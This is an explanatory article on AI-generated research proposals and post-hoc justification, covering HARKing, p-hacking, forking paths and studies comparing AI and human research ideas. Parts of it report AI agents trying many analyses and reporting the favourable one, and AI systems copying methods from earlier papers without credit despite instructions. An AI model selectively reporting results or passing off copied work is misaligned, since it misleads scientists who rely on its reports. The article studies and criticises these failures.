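# AI-generated research proposals and post-hoc justification in science

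## What post-hoc justification is and why it weakens evidence

AI-generated research proposals are plans for scientific studies written by a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some newer systems also carry out the plan by writing the analysis code, running it and drafting the paper. Post-hoc justification is the much older habit of settling on a conclusion first and then selecting or building the reasons and evidence for it, which a person or a program can do. The skill used to write a convincing plan for testing a claim can also be used to make a convincing case for a claim that nobody tested fairly. This matters to any scientist, and especially to people who work on AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and checking that they do, because a persuasive mistake in that field could lead a company to trust a system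 it should not.

### How language models produce research proposals

A research proposal contains a question or hypothesis, the reasons it matters and a plan for testing it. A thorough one also covers the data and measures, the method that any new method has to beat, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. The research idea is the core of the proposal before anyone has worked out the plan, and it may be only a sentence or two long.

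A proposal's novelty, feasibility and quality are easy to confuse. Novelty is how far the idea differs from what researchers have already published or tried. Feasibility is whether a given team could do the work with the time, money, data and skills it has. Quality is harder to define, but it is roughly how much anyone would learn from doing the study well. A plan to predict share prices from whale song is probably novel, and it is feasible for anyone with enough recordings, but it is almost certainly worthless. A direct replication of an influential experiment is not novel, but it may be the most useful study a field could run. More novel ideas also tend to be less feasible, because people have usually done the easy things already.

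Most idea generators follow the same broad sequence. Given a topic, the program searches a database of papers and puts the most relevant abstracts into the model's prompt. It then runs the model many times, perhaps thousands, to collect short candidate ideas. Many of these repeat one another, so the program converts each candidate into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and discards any that are too close to one it has already kept. It then ranks the remaining ideas, often with an LLM judge, a language model instructed to score or compare them. Finally, the model expands the top few into full proposals with methods, datasets and experimental steps.

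So the top three proposals are the ones that seemed best out of a large pool. This is mostly fine for ideas, since an idea is not evidence for itself and the experiment has yet to be run. The same kind of selection is a problem when applied to *results*, and methodologists have several names for it.

### HARKing, p-hacking and forking paths

The psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the word HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) defines it as presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as if the researcher had held it beforehand. *When Does HARKing Hurt?* (Rubin, 2017) gives the example of a researcher who expects that expressing prejudice will raise people's self-esteem but finds that it lowers it. The researcher then writes the paper as though she had predicted the drop and never mentions her original hypothesis. Across six surveys that Rubin collected,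 between 27% and 58% of researchers admitted to HARKing at least once, with an average of 43%.

HARKing changes the hypothesis to fit the result, whereas in p-hacking the researcher keeps the hypothesis, tries several analyses and reports the one that reaches statistical significance. By convention, a result is significant when data at least that extreme would occur less than 5% of the time under the null hypothesis that there is no effect or difference. A single planned test therefore has a false-positive rate of 5%. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated how four common choices change that rate, using 15,000 random samples with no effect in them for each scenario. Choosing between two outcome measures or their average raised the rate to 9.5%. Adding ten more participants per group when the first twenty gave no significant result raised it to 7.7%.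 Choosing whether and how to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, choosing whether to drop one of three experimental conditions raised it to 12.6%, and combining all four raised it to 60.7%.

They also did it for real. Twenty undergraduates listened either to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or to an instrumental track, and the analysis, which controlled for the age of each student's father, showed that the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (p = .040). The participants and the statistics were genuine. Simmons and colleagues do not put this sort of thing down to malice. They blame the wish for a significant result together with real ambiguity about the right choice: in about 30 published articles that they looked through, the cut-off for a response that was "too slow" ran anywhere from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds, and some authors used a percentage or a number of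 standard deviations instead. None of these rules is plainly wrong, so any of them is available as an excuse. (The label "p-hacking" came a few years later, as Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recall.)

The same problem can arise when a researcher runs only one test, as *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) explains. Let *y* be the data and φ the specification, meaning one complete set of analytic choices (sample, variables, controls, model and test). A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes the test statistic T(y; φ). A researcher who is fishing computes T(y; φ) for many values of φ and reports the best result. The intermediate case is T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose specification depends on the data. The forking paths are the many defensible choices that could each have led to a different result.

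Gelman and Loken's best illustration is a pair of studies on the menstrual cycle that appeared in the same journal in the same year. One, on whether women wear red or pink when most fertile, counted days 6 to 14 as the fertile window and compared them with all other days. The other, on voting, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Each choice had some precedent, but neither team had registered it beforehand. Gelman and Loken accept the clothing researchers' word that they did not search through analyses for a significant result. They object that the 5% limit on false positives applies across all the datasets that might have come up, including those for which the same researchers would have found a different test natural. This problem remains even if the researchers are sincere and a computer log shows only one analysis.

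### The clever arguer

Two essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, discuss the same problem outside statistics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Certain signs help indicate which one. For instance, boxes with diamonds are more likely to carry a blue stamp. A "clever arguer" sells his services to whichever box owner bids more. He writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and none that favours A. A curious inquirer lists all the signs for both boxes and only then writes a probability at the bottom.

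The two sheets may look alike, but the inquirer would have written something else if the signs had been different, whereas the arguer's conclusion depended only on the bids. Yudkowsky argues that once the conclusion is written at the bottom of the page, nothing added above it can change how well it tracks the contents of the boxes.

### How much a report is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When a supporting report arrives,

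new odds = old odds × P(report, if the claim is true) ÷ P(report, if the claim is false).

The last two terms make up the likelihood ratio. A report supports a claim only to the extent that the report was more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false.

Take a researcher who fixes one test in advance. The test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real effect 80% of the time, and a 5% false-positive rate. A positive report then has a ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, and a reader who started at even odds should end up about 94% confident. Now take a searcher who keeps going until something supportive turns up, and who succeeds in 99% of the cases where the claim is true and in 90% of those where it is false. The ratio is 0.99 ÷ 0.90 = 1.1, and the same reader should move from 50% to about 52%. The two reports could be word for word identical. (If the searcher came back with nothing,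 that would be informative, since it cuts the odds tenfold. Reports of that sort seldom reach print.)

The 90% figure is invented, but ordinary practice can come uncomfortably close to it. If a researcher runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level and none of the effects exist, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rubin uses this calculation to show what a reader misses when a paper mentions only the one success. Even if such a search never missed a true effect, its likelihood ratio could not exceed 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Combined, the four liberties simulated by Simmons and colleagues give about the same limit. An AI analyst is a language-model agent that receives data and a question, runs code and reports a conclusion. Experimenters can measure its false-positive rate directly by giving it data that contain no effect.

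Nothing here requires a lie. In Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads? Yudkowsky's answer is that it could be almost anything, and the arithmetic bears him out:

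- If the speaker chose those three flips before tossing, the ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the probability is 89%.
- If the speaker always names every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability falls to 6%.
- If the speaker picks three heads at random whenever there are at least three to pick from, the ratio is only about 1.4, because ten flips of either coin usually contain three heads. The probability is 59%.

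A listener has to weigh a statement in light of the rule the speaker used to choose it. If the listener doesn't know that rule, they can't tell how much weight to give the statement.

Yudkowsky warns in both essays that people who would rather not change their minds can abuse this discount by dismissing an opponent as only a clever arguer. A blue stamp on box B remains evidence no matter who points it out. He thinks the discount should be heaviest for a listener who is new to a subject and has heard only one side of it. Two opposed arguers, as in a courtroom, do almost as well as one honest inquirer when the question has just two answers, though he doubts that this holds for questions with many sides.

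*Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023), a pseudonymous reply, objects that a convincing case for a falsehood is hard to make. Many who attempt one fail, so a successful case is weak evidence that its conclusion is true. This seems right. The strength of this evidence, measured by the likelihood ratio, depends on how likely the arguer is to fail when the claim is false. Anything that makes failure rarer, such as money, skill or a capable language model, pushes the ratio towards 1.

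### The case for hypotheses after the fact

Much of science starts with a surprise, and it would be absurd to forbid researchers from explaining one. Kerr conceded that whether HARKing does more harm than good is a complex question, though he suspected that it does. Most critics object to concealing that a hypothesis came after the results. In *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking*, Hollenbeck and Wright (2017) argue that researchers are never justified in slipping an after-the-fact hypothesis into a paper's introduction, but that openly offering one in the discussion section can help science. Simmons and colleagues point out that researchers who preregister, recording their hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data, can still explore as much as they like, and that readers can then tell the planned analyses from the rest. Gelman and Loken are also sympathetic to researchers who say "we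 found what we found", provided they stop relying on the p-value.

Rubin goes further and argues that some undisclosed HARKing does no harm. He separates three practices.

The one practice he says researchers must always disclose is *building a hypothesis out of the results*, because those results had no chance of contradicting the hypothesis. The hypothesis may still well be true if the data are good and it is simple and fits earlier work. Someone who sees 66 heads in 100 tosses and concludes that the coin favours heads has better evidence than someone who concludes the opposite from three tosses.

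Rubin considers it harmless to retrieve a hypothesis from the literature after seeing the results. Whoever published the hypothesis had never seen these data, so the data can still refute it.

Leaving out a failed hypothesis is harmful if the test was rigorous or if the hypothesis bears on the paper's conclusions. Otherwise, it just saves the reader time.

The argument about retrieval now looks the most vulnerable. A large literature contains published hypotheses that match many possible results, and a language model with a search tool can find one in minutes. Rubin anticipates part of this problem. He counts picking only the hypotheses that fit as suppression, asks researchers to also report those that did not, and trusts knowledgeable reviewers to notice a lopsided selection. That works in principle, but it depends on a search that the reader never sees.

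Mohseni's *HARKing* focuses on the starting odds, which the ratio multiplies, rather than on the ratio itself. On this account, HARKing makes published findings less reliable when the hypotheses researchers pick after seeing data were less likely to be true to begin with than those they would have picked beforehand, and more reliable when they were more likely to be true. Starting odds matter a great deal even when testing is honest. Suppose researchers run the fixed test from above on 1,000 hypotheses. If 100 are true, they get 80 true positives and 45 false positives, so 36% of their findings are wrong. If 500 are true, only 6% of their findings are wrong.

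AI can affect both numbers. A system that proposes better hypotheses raises the odds before any test takes place. Given a finished result, the same system can easily supply a mechanism, a supporting citation and a defence of an odd choice of control variable, about as well for a false result as for a true one. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an AI agent tried 100 specifications on a dataset and chose one to report in roughly 15 minutes, for about $1.68. When a well-argued analysis took a research team months, its existence was slight evidence that its claim was true, but it is much weaker evidence when an analysis costs so little.

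## Scientists' ratings of AI-generated ideas

The easiest way to judge a research idea is to ask people who know the field. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, a study involving more than 100 researchers. Ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were rated as more novel than those of human experts, though the result applies to AI as of mid-2024. Later studies have borrowed from the design.

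### A blind comparison in 2024

All 104 participants worked in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine wrote ideas and 79 reviewed them. Some did both, but nobody reviewed their own idea. Most of the writers were PhD students. Each writer had ten days to produce one idea and was paid $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that reviewers liked best. Writers spent an average of five and a half hours on their ideas.

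The ideas all concerned prompting, or improving a model's output mainly by changing its instructions. Si and colleagues chose prompting because such projects need little computing power, so other researchers could carry the ideas out later. They set seven topics: bias, coding, safety, multilingual use, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer picked one, and the AI system then produced an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, one side might have scored higher only because it had picked more exciting topics.

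The AI system generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, dropped the near-duplicates and ran the rest through a five-round tournament in which an LLM judge compared them in pairs. Reviewers rated three sets of 49 ideas: the human ideas, the AI ideas that ranked highest in the tournament, and AI ideas that the first author picked by hand from the same pool. Only 17 ideas appeared in both AI sets.

The human writers and the model filled in the same template, with fields for the problem, the method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in one style, and the first author checked that the human ones had lost no content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reviewers wrote 298 blind reviews and spent about half an hour on each. Their average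 scores were as follows.

| Score (1–10) | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas picked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The 0.8-point gap in novelty is real but modest. Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. If their distribution was roughly bell-shaped, a random novelty score for an AI idea would be higher than one for a human idea about 62% of the time.

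Si and colleagues tested the differences between ratings of AI and human ideas in three ways, correcting each time for multiple comparisons. The first test treated every review as a separate data point, the second averaged the reviews of each idea, and the third compared each reviewer's average rating for AI ideas with their average for human ones. The choice of test is a forking path of the kind Gelman and Loken describe, and reporting all three lets readers see which results depend on that choice. AI ideas scored significantly higher on novelty in all three tests. They also scored significantly higher on excitement in the first and third tests, but not in the second (p = .08). In the abstract, Si and colleagues describe the AI ideas as slightly weaker on feasibility, but that difference was not significant in any test, and the study was too small to settle it. They also disclosed that,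 before the study, two of them had predicted no difference and one had predicted that the AI would win.

The reviewers' written comments were consistent with their scores. They often called the AI ideas fresh but said they were vague about implementation, used the wrong datasets or left out an obvious method to compare against. One AI plan involved retraining BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, although the prompt had told the system to consider feasibility. Reviewers found the human ideas more incremental and better grounded in existing work.

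### What the controls leave open

The study's design makes it unlikely that topic choice, formatting, or prejudice for or against AI produced the gap. Length might have contributed a little, since the AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902.

The AI also had more chances than the humans because, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, its ideas came from extensive sampling while each human contributed one idea. I would expect this to matter a great deal if the system could identify its best ideas, but apparently it could not. When Si and colleagues asked LLM judges to separate the ideas experts had scored highest from those scored lowest, the best judge, the one used in the system's own tournament, was right 53.3% of the time. Picking ideas by hand raised the novelty score by only 0.17. The AI ideas that reached reviewers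 were therefore probably not much better than the average idea the system generated.

A more serious doubt is whether the human ideas were the writers' best. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 writers said they had come up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their own past ideas. So the model's ideas beat roughly median ones from people working to a deadline. A researcher with an excellent idea has good reason to keep it for their own paper, and a $1,000 bonus probably does not change that.

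Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas generated per topic were distinct, even though the prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model to avoid repeating them. The share of new ideas fell with every batch until the number of distinct ideas almost stopped growing. Generating ten times as many would have cost ten times as much and probably added little. This repetition also means that if thousands of researchers ask the same model the same question, many of them will get the same answers.

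### Hypotheses for the authors' own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked a different question on a much larger scale in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in those papers. About two-thirds of the preprints were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, the main preprint site for computing and mathematics, because models have often been trained on its papers and because few of those papers test hypotheses in the usual sense.

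For each paper, a model extracted the authors' hypotheses and, separately, a short account of the background and the open question. A filter discarded any account containing a sentence too similar to one of the hypotheses. Two annotators checked 300 of the accounts. One judged that 92% gave no clue to the direction of the authors' answer, and the other judged that 82% did not. Bao and colleagues then gave the accounts to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. The models, most of them from 2024 or 2025, included GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek R1 and several sizes of Llama 3.1.

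Each author received five hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. After passing a short test on the rating criteria, they scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and from 1 to 7 on how likely they were to pursue it in a new paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

About 6% of the 112,101 people who received the invitation responded. Bao and colleagues found no difference between respondents and non-respondents in age, publications, citations or earlier use of AI in research. They could not check whether the two groups also had similar opinions about AI. Some recipients evidently had strong opinions, since some sent abuse and others asked to collaborate.

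The scientists in this study rated only AI-generated hypotheses, with no human ones for comparison, and they knew that a model had written them. They were also judging alternatives to ideas in their own papers. The study can show which AI hypotheses scientists prefer and how preferences vary between scientists, but it cannot show whether the hypotheses were better or worse than a colleague's would have been. Scores averaged around the middle of the scale. In a pilot with 400 scientists, 241 were satisfied or at least content with the ideas, and the others found them superficially plausible but incoherent.

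### Which hypotheses scientists would pursue

Scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. Bao and colleagues compared each scientist's ratings with that scientist's own average, which removes the difference between generous and harsh raters. A hypothesis rated one point more probable scored 0.31 points higher on willingness to pursue, while an extra point of feasibility added 0.13 and an extra point of novelty 0.12. If two hypotheses are equally feasible, but one is two points more probable and the other two points more novel, the more probable one scores about 0.38 points higher on the seven-point scale.

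Scientists also rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more probable but less novel. They were more willing to pursue these hypotheses, even with all three ratings held constant.

Bao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists are risk-averse, especially in biology and medicine, where probability carried the most weight and failed experiments are expensive. They may be right, but another possible reason is that the scientists rating the ideas had already finished the study from which the puzzle came. If their data supported their own hypothesis, a similar one was more likely to be true, and they may have known that some of the others were false. Their probability ratings are therefore better informed than an ordinary reviewer's, and their preference for familiar ideas partly reflects what they had just found.

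Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses. The gap between the least and most cited scientists in a field was 0.16 points after adjusting for the ratings. Seniority had no detectable relation to the ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability themselves, so the senior scientists apparently did not think the ideas were worse. They just did not want to work on them. (A professor with a full research programme may have perfectly good reasons for this.)

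Most of this reluctance among highly cited scientists comes from social scientists. In the model that lets the effect differ by field, the gap between the least and most cited is about 0.51 points in social science and 0.06 to 0.12 points in the other three fields. Medical scientists were the most willing overall, about 8% above social scientists, but the fields hardly differed among the least-cited third of respondents.

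Social scientists also gave the lowest scores for novelty, feasibility and probability, though by small margins. Bao and colleagues checked whether the models' training data contained less social science and found no sign of this in a sample of training text. They also considered whether the models were producing common sense about human behaviour, but common-sense ideas should have received high probability ratings. They suggest that models do worse in social science because it has many competing theories and no consensus to reproduce. They call this an interpretation, and the low scores could equally be due to social scientists rating more harshly.

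### More variety, but few predictions of no effect

The repetition that Si and colleagues saw may have eased. Bao and colleagues compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They measured how widely the models' hypotheses spread out in meaning from their starting puzzles. The reasoning models' hypotheses spread about 1.3 to 2.1 times as widely as the chat models', depending on the method and the sample, and their spread did not differ significantly from that of the human authors' hypotheses. But each model answered only once per paper, so the comparison does not show how soon a reasoning model would start repeating itself if asked the same question 4,000 times.

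The variety in the AI-generated ideas did not extend to null hypotheses. Bao and colleagues counted only *substantive* null hypotheses, where the researcher expects to find no effect, and not the ones behind nearly every statistical test. In one of their examples, the human authors predicted that altering the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not affect their hostility towards the other party, because that hostility rests on stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would reduce hostility, and o3 predicted a reduction among weak partisans and an increase among strong ones.

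Human authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and all 26 models did so less often. In a follow-up on 10,000 papers, the human authors did so in 103. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the highest count of any model, at 33, while o3 had 2. The reasoning models were among the lowest, so whatever widened their range of ideas did not lead them to propose nulls more often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed a null, none of the models did.

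The gap remained when Bao and colleagues gave models the paper's whole introduction, when they let one model search the web, and when they repeated the exercise with journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint. They mainly suspect the training data, because journals publish few null results and models learn from what journals publish. Training models to please users could also contribute. Two of three models proposed far fewer null results after that stage of training than before it, but the third proposed slightly more.

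I am cautious about the size of the gap for two reasons. First, the prompt specified hypotheses that were "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and the word "publishable" could reasonably steer a model that has learned from journals away from predicting a null. Second, the human hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have decided that they expected no effect only after finding none. Rubin's surveys suggest that this practice, a form of HARKing, is common. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that authors could also draw on experience and preliminary results that no model had.

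The absolute numbers are small too, but the omission matters more than one would expect from them. Suppose a researcher asks a model for ten hypotheses about social media feeds and hostility, and all ten predict an effect. She picks the most plausible and designs a study to detect it. If the study finds nothing, it looks like a failure, and the obvious next step is to try a subgroup, another measure of hostility or a different set of controls until she finds an effect. If she had predicted no effect, she would have needed a sample large enough to rule out any effect worth caring about, and a clear effect would have proved her wrong. A list without any predictions of no effect pushes research towards confirmation before anyone has collected data. Scientists' preference for probable and familiar hypotheses probably adds to this tendency.

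Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no statement of a null result or null hypothesis. That share had been falling, perhaps because of preregistration and other reforms. It rose again after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and rose more in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The average topic of each field also moved away from its 2010 position faster than before, and in medicine the range of topics narrowed.

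The timing is suggestive, but this is weak evidence that AI caused the change. Bao and colleagues could not tell which papers had used a language model, and it is rarely clear from an abstract whether a null statement began as a prediction or as a disappointing result. They did rule out AI polishing as a simple explanation, because the rate of null statements did not change when they had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. They also built a simulation in which heavy use of AI hides null results and reduces a field's knowledge, but they chose its parameters by hand and offer it only as an illustration.

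### Scores from LLM judges

Because expert ratings are slow and expensive, many idea generators rely on LLM judges instead. Bao and colleagues gave three of them (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the web) the same criteria as the scientists. No judge's scores correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure. The judges rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists often gave low scores. Explicitly telling the judges to use very low and very high scores barely helped.

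The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than human ones for the same puzzles. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses 7.30 for novelty and the human ones 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. Neither model's ratings differed significantly on feasibility or probability. Si and colleagues' reviewers also found AI ideas more novel, so the models may not be entirely wrong about the direction of the difference. However, the authors in the larger survey rated no human hypotheses, so their ratings can't confirm it.

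Training on expert ratings helped models predict which hypotheses scientists would prefer. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. Versions specialised in biology and social science picked the one the scientist preferred 62% to 69% of the time. They compare this with how often two independent conference reviewers prefer the same paper, which is 61% of the time. The comparison is loose, because predicting one person's preferences between short hypotheses is a different task from getting two people to agree about full papers.

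### Smaller comparisons from 2026

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues compared human and AI plans for eight projects conceived by human experts, on subjects from gravitational waves to laser fabrication. For each project, a human researcher and three AI assistants (ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, in versions from mid-2025) wrote a one-page plan from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers then scored the 32 plans blind on a five-point scale.

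The human panel gave the human plans 3.52 on average and the AI plans 3.51. The AI plans scored lowest on feasibility, timeline and risk, which fits the complaints from Si and colleagues' reviewers about impractical details. The two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the human plans about the same as the panel did but gave the AI plans around 4.4. Bao and colleagues found that older AI judges favoured AI work on novelty, whereas these much newer ones favoured it on planning quality.

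Human reviewers' average scores for the AI and human plans were tied, but they preferred the human plan in five of the eight projects. One very thin human plan scored only 2.4 and pulled the human average down. Liu and colleagues stress that the AI advantage shrank as the human plan got better, with a correlation of −0.95. This is partly arithmetic, since a higher score for the human plan automatically reduces the gap. The blinding was weaker than in the 2024 study. Liu and colleagues corrected only the grammar of the human plans, and reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones. Because all the ideas came from people, the study tests planning and provides no evidence about novelty.

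Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines*, asked whether more elaborate systems produce more novel proposals, partly in response to reports that simple prompting repeats published methods under new names. Six experts rated five proposals, one from each system, from 0 to 5. Average novelty ranged from 2.17 for a system that repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft to 4.17 for the two best. With only one proposal per system, a low score could easily reflect a bad proposal rather than a bad method. The study also had no human proposals for comparison.

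These studies disagree on whether novelty comes at the expense of feasibility. Saraogi and colleagues found a weak positive correlation between the two ratings (0.23), and Si and colleagues found almost none (−0.07). In Bao and colleagues' survey, the hypotheses closest to the surveyed authors' own work scored higher on feasibility and lower on novelty. Those authors knew what a study in their area involved, which may have made the trade-off easier to see.

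### What a rating can show before the experiment

Experts can reliably spot some faults by reading a proposal, such as a dataset that lacks what the plan needs or computing that would cost more than the team has. They can also recognise an idea they have read before. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to explain why a proposal was not new. A high novelty score is less informative, since the reviewer may simply not have read the paper that already contains the idea.

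Experts often disagree about which ideas are good. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half to find the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two large AI conferences agreed 66% and 72% of the time. The disagreement largely averages out over 49 human and 49 AI ideas, so it doesn't invalidate the comparison between the two groups. But it makes ratings a poor way to choose the single best idea from a list, which is what someone using an idea generator usually wants to do.

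Reviewers also seem to reward the wrong qualities for predicting results. In the 2024 study, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Zhang and colleagues describe MLRC-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents propose machine-learning methods and then have to make them work. Ratings of the methods' novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with their performance. Novelty is therefore little help in predicting what will work, although Zhang and colleagues note that this does not make the novelty ratings wrong, since a new method can perform badly. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out human and AI ideas in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the human ideas did better on many measures.

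## Checking novelty against earlier work and with LLM judges

### Tracing proposals to their sources

Reviewers who call an idea novel usually haven't searched for earlier versions of it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to presume that each one was copied and find its source. Si and colleagues' system had generated 40 of the documents.

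Each expert chose three documents out of five to match their specialism, and often spent more than an hour on one. They scored each document's similarity to earlier work from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method matched an existing one part by part, and a 4 meant that the document had borrowed a significant portion. Gupta and Pruthi then contacted the researchers who wrote the supposed source papers, and these researchers confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The figure is 36% if it includes cases where the researchers could not be reached. The copied documents did not credit their sources, and the system's prompt had included an instruction not to copy or build on the retrieved papers.

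Automatic checks missed these cases, and Gupta and Pruthi ran a separate experiment to find out why. They had a language model deliberately plagiarise known papers, so they knew the source of each result, and then ran several detectors on the output, including Turnitin, the commercial program many universities use to check student essays. The detectors had to find the source paper and then compare the two texts, and they mostly failed to find the source. A model can rename an old method and describe it in new vocabulary, which leaves few shared phrases to search for.

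The 24% figure is hard to interpret without a human baseline. If the same experts had read 50 human proposals under the same instructions, they would have found some borrowing there too. A peer reviewer of the paper raised this objection. In reply, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to search the published reviews of 990 human-written papers from four conferences in 2016 and 2017 for complaints of serious copying. The rate ranged from 0.8% to 6.3% across the conferences. But those reviewers were not looking for copying, and Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that such reviewers tend to miss it. These figures therefore probably understate the human rate, perhaps by a lot.

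Telling experts to presume plagiarism also makes them more likely to see it. Gupta and Pruthi compare this to looking for bugs in software, where someone who expects bugs finds more of them and anyone can then confirm that they are real. The analogy is only partly right, because deciding that a proposal borrowed a "significant" portion takes more judgement than confirming that a program crashes. The people who confirmed the experts' decisions were authors who had been told that an AI had copied their work, and few of them had much reason to disagree.

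The sample includes ten documents that the first author examined before the main study, scoring six of them 4 or higher. If all six were confirmed in the check with the source authors, they make up half of the 12 confirmed cases. Without those ten documents, the confirmed rate would be between 15% and 30%. The team behind the AI Scientist, an automated research system whose papers were also in the sample, replied that many of the overlaps were missing citations, a mistake human authors also make.

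Even so, the study weakens the case that AI proposals are novel. Experts had rated one system's proposals as more novel than people's, but several had close precedents that reviewers missed when they were not looking for any. We don't know whether the human proposals in the 2024 comparison would have done any better. A fairly inexpensive way to find out would be to mix human and AI proposals and have experts search all of them for precedents with equal suspicion.

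### The kinds of idea that models overproduce

An idea with no single source can still be predictable. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for patterns that only show up across thousands of ideas. They took 11,683 papers from three large machine-learning conferences and from *Nature Communications*, which covers most of natural science. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to it. Nine models then each proposed an idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, without seeing the paper itself.

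Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to sort every idea by the gap that motivated it and by the kind of method it proposed, with seven categories for each. On a trial set of 150 papers, the model's labels agreed closely with those of two of the authors (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8).

The models kept proposing to connect things. In 12.1% of the human ideas, the motivation was that some literatures, methods or bodies of evidence were disconnected and needed a bridge. For the nine models, the share ran from 47.1% to 64.2%. Synthesis or unification was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas. To measure the overall gap, Chen and colleagues used the total variation distance,

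TVD = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|,

where P(c) and Q(c) are the shares of human and AI ideas in category c. It gives the fraction of ideas that would have to change category for the two distributions to match. For motivations, the closest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a distance of 0.35, and the furthest had 0.52.

In a follow-up on two of the models, Chen and colleagues reduced each idea to one sentence and compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34% of the AI ideas and 2% of the human ones. The human authors were about ten times as likely as the models to *replace* something, such as a brittle component in an existing method, and more likely to separate two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one. Although the two models came from different companies, their ideas were closer in meaning to each other than to the human idea from the same starting point.

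Favouring bridges is a different fault from vagueness. The annotator rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the human ones, yet Claude's ideas still leaned heavily towards bridges.

Chen and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode raised the share of bridge ideas from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This seems to contradict Bao and colleagues, who found that reasoning models produced more varied hypotheses than chat models. Both results could be right, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the ideas were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues measured what kind of idea they were. Ideas that connect very different pairs of things can be far apart in meaning and still all be bridge ideas.

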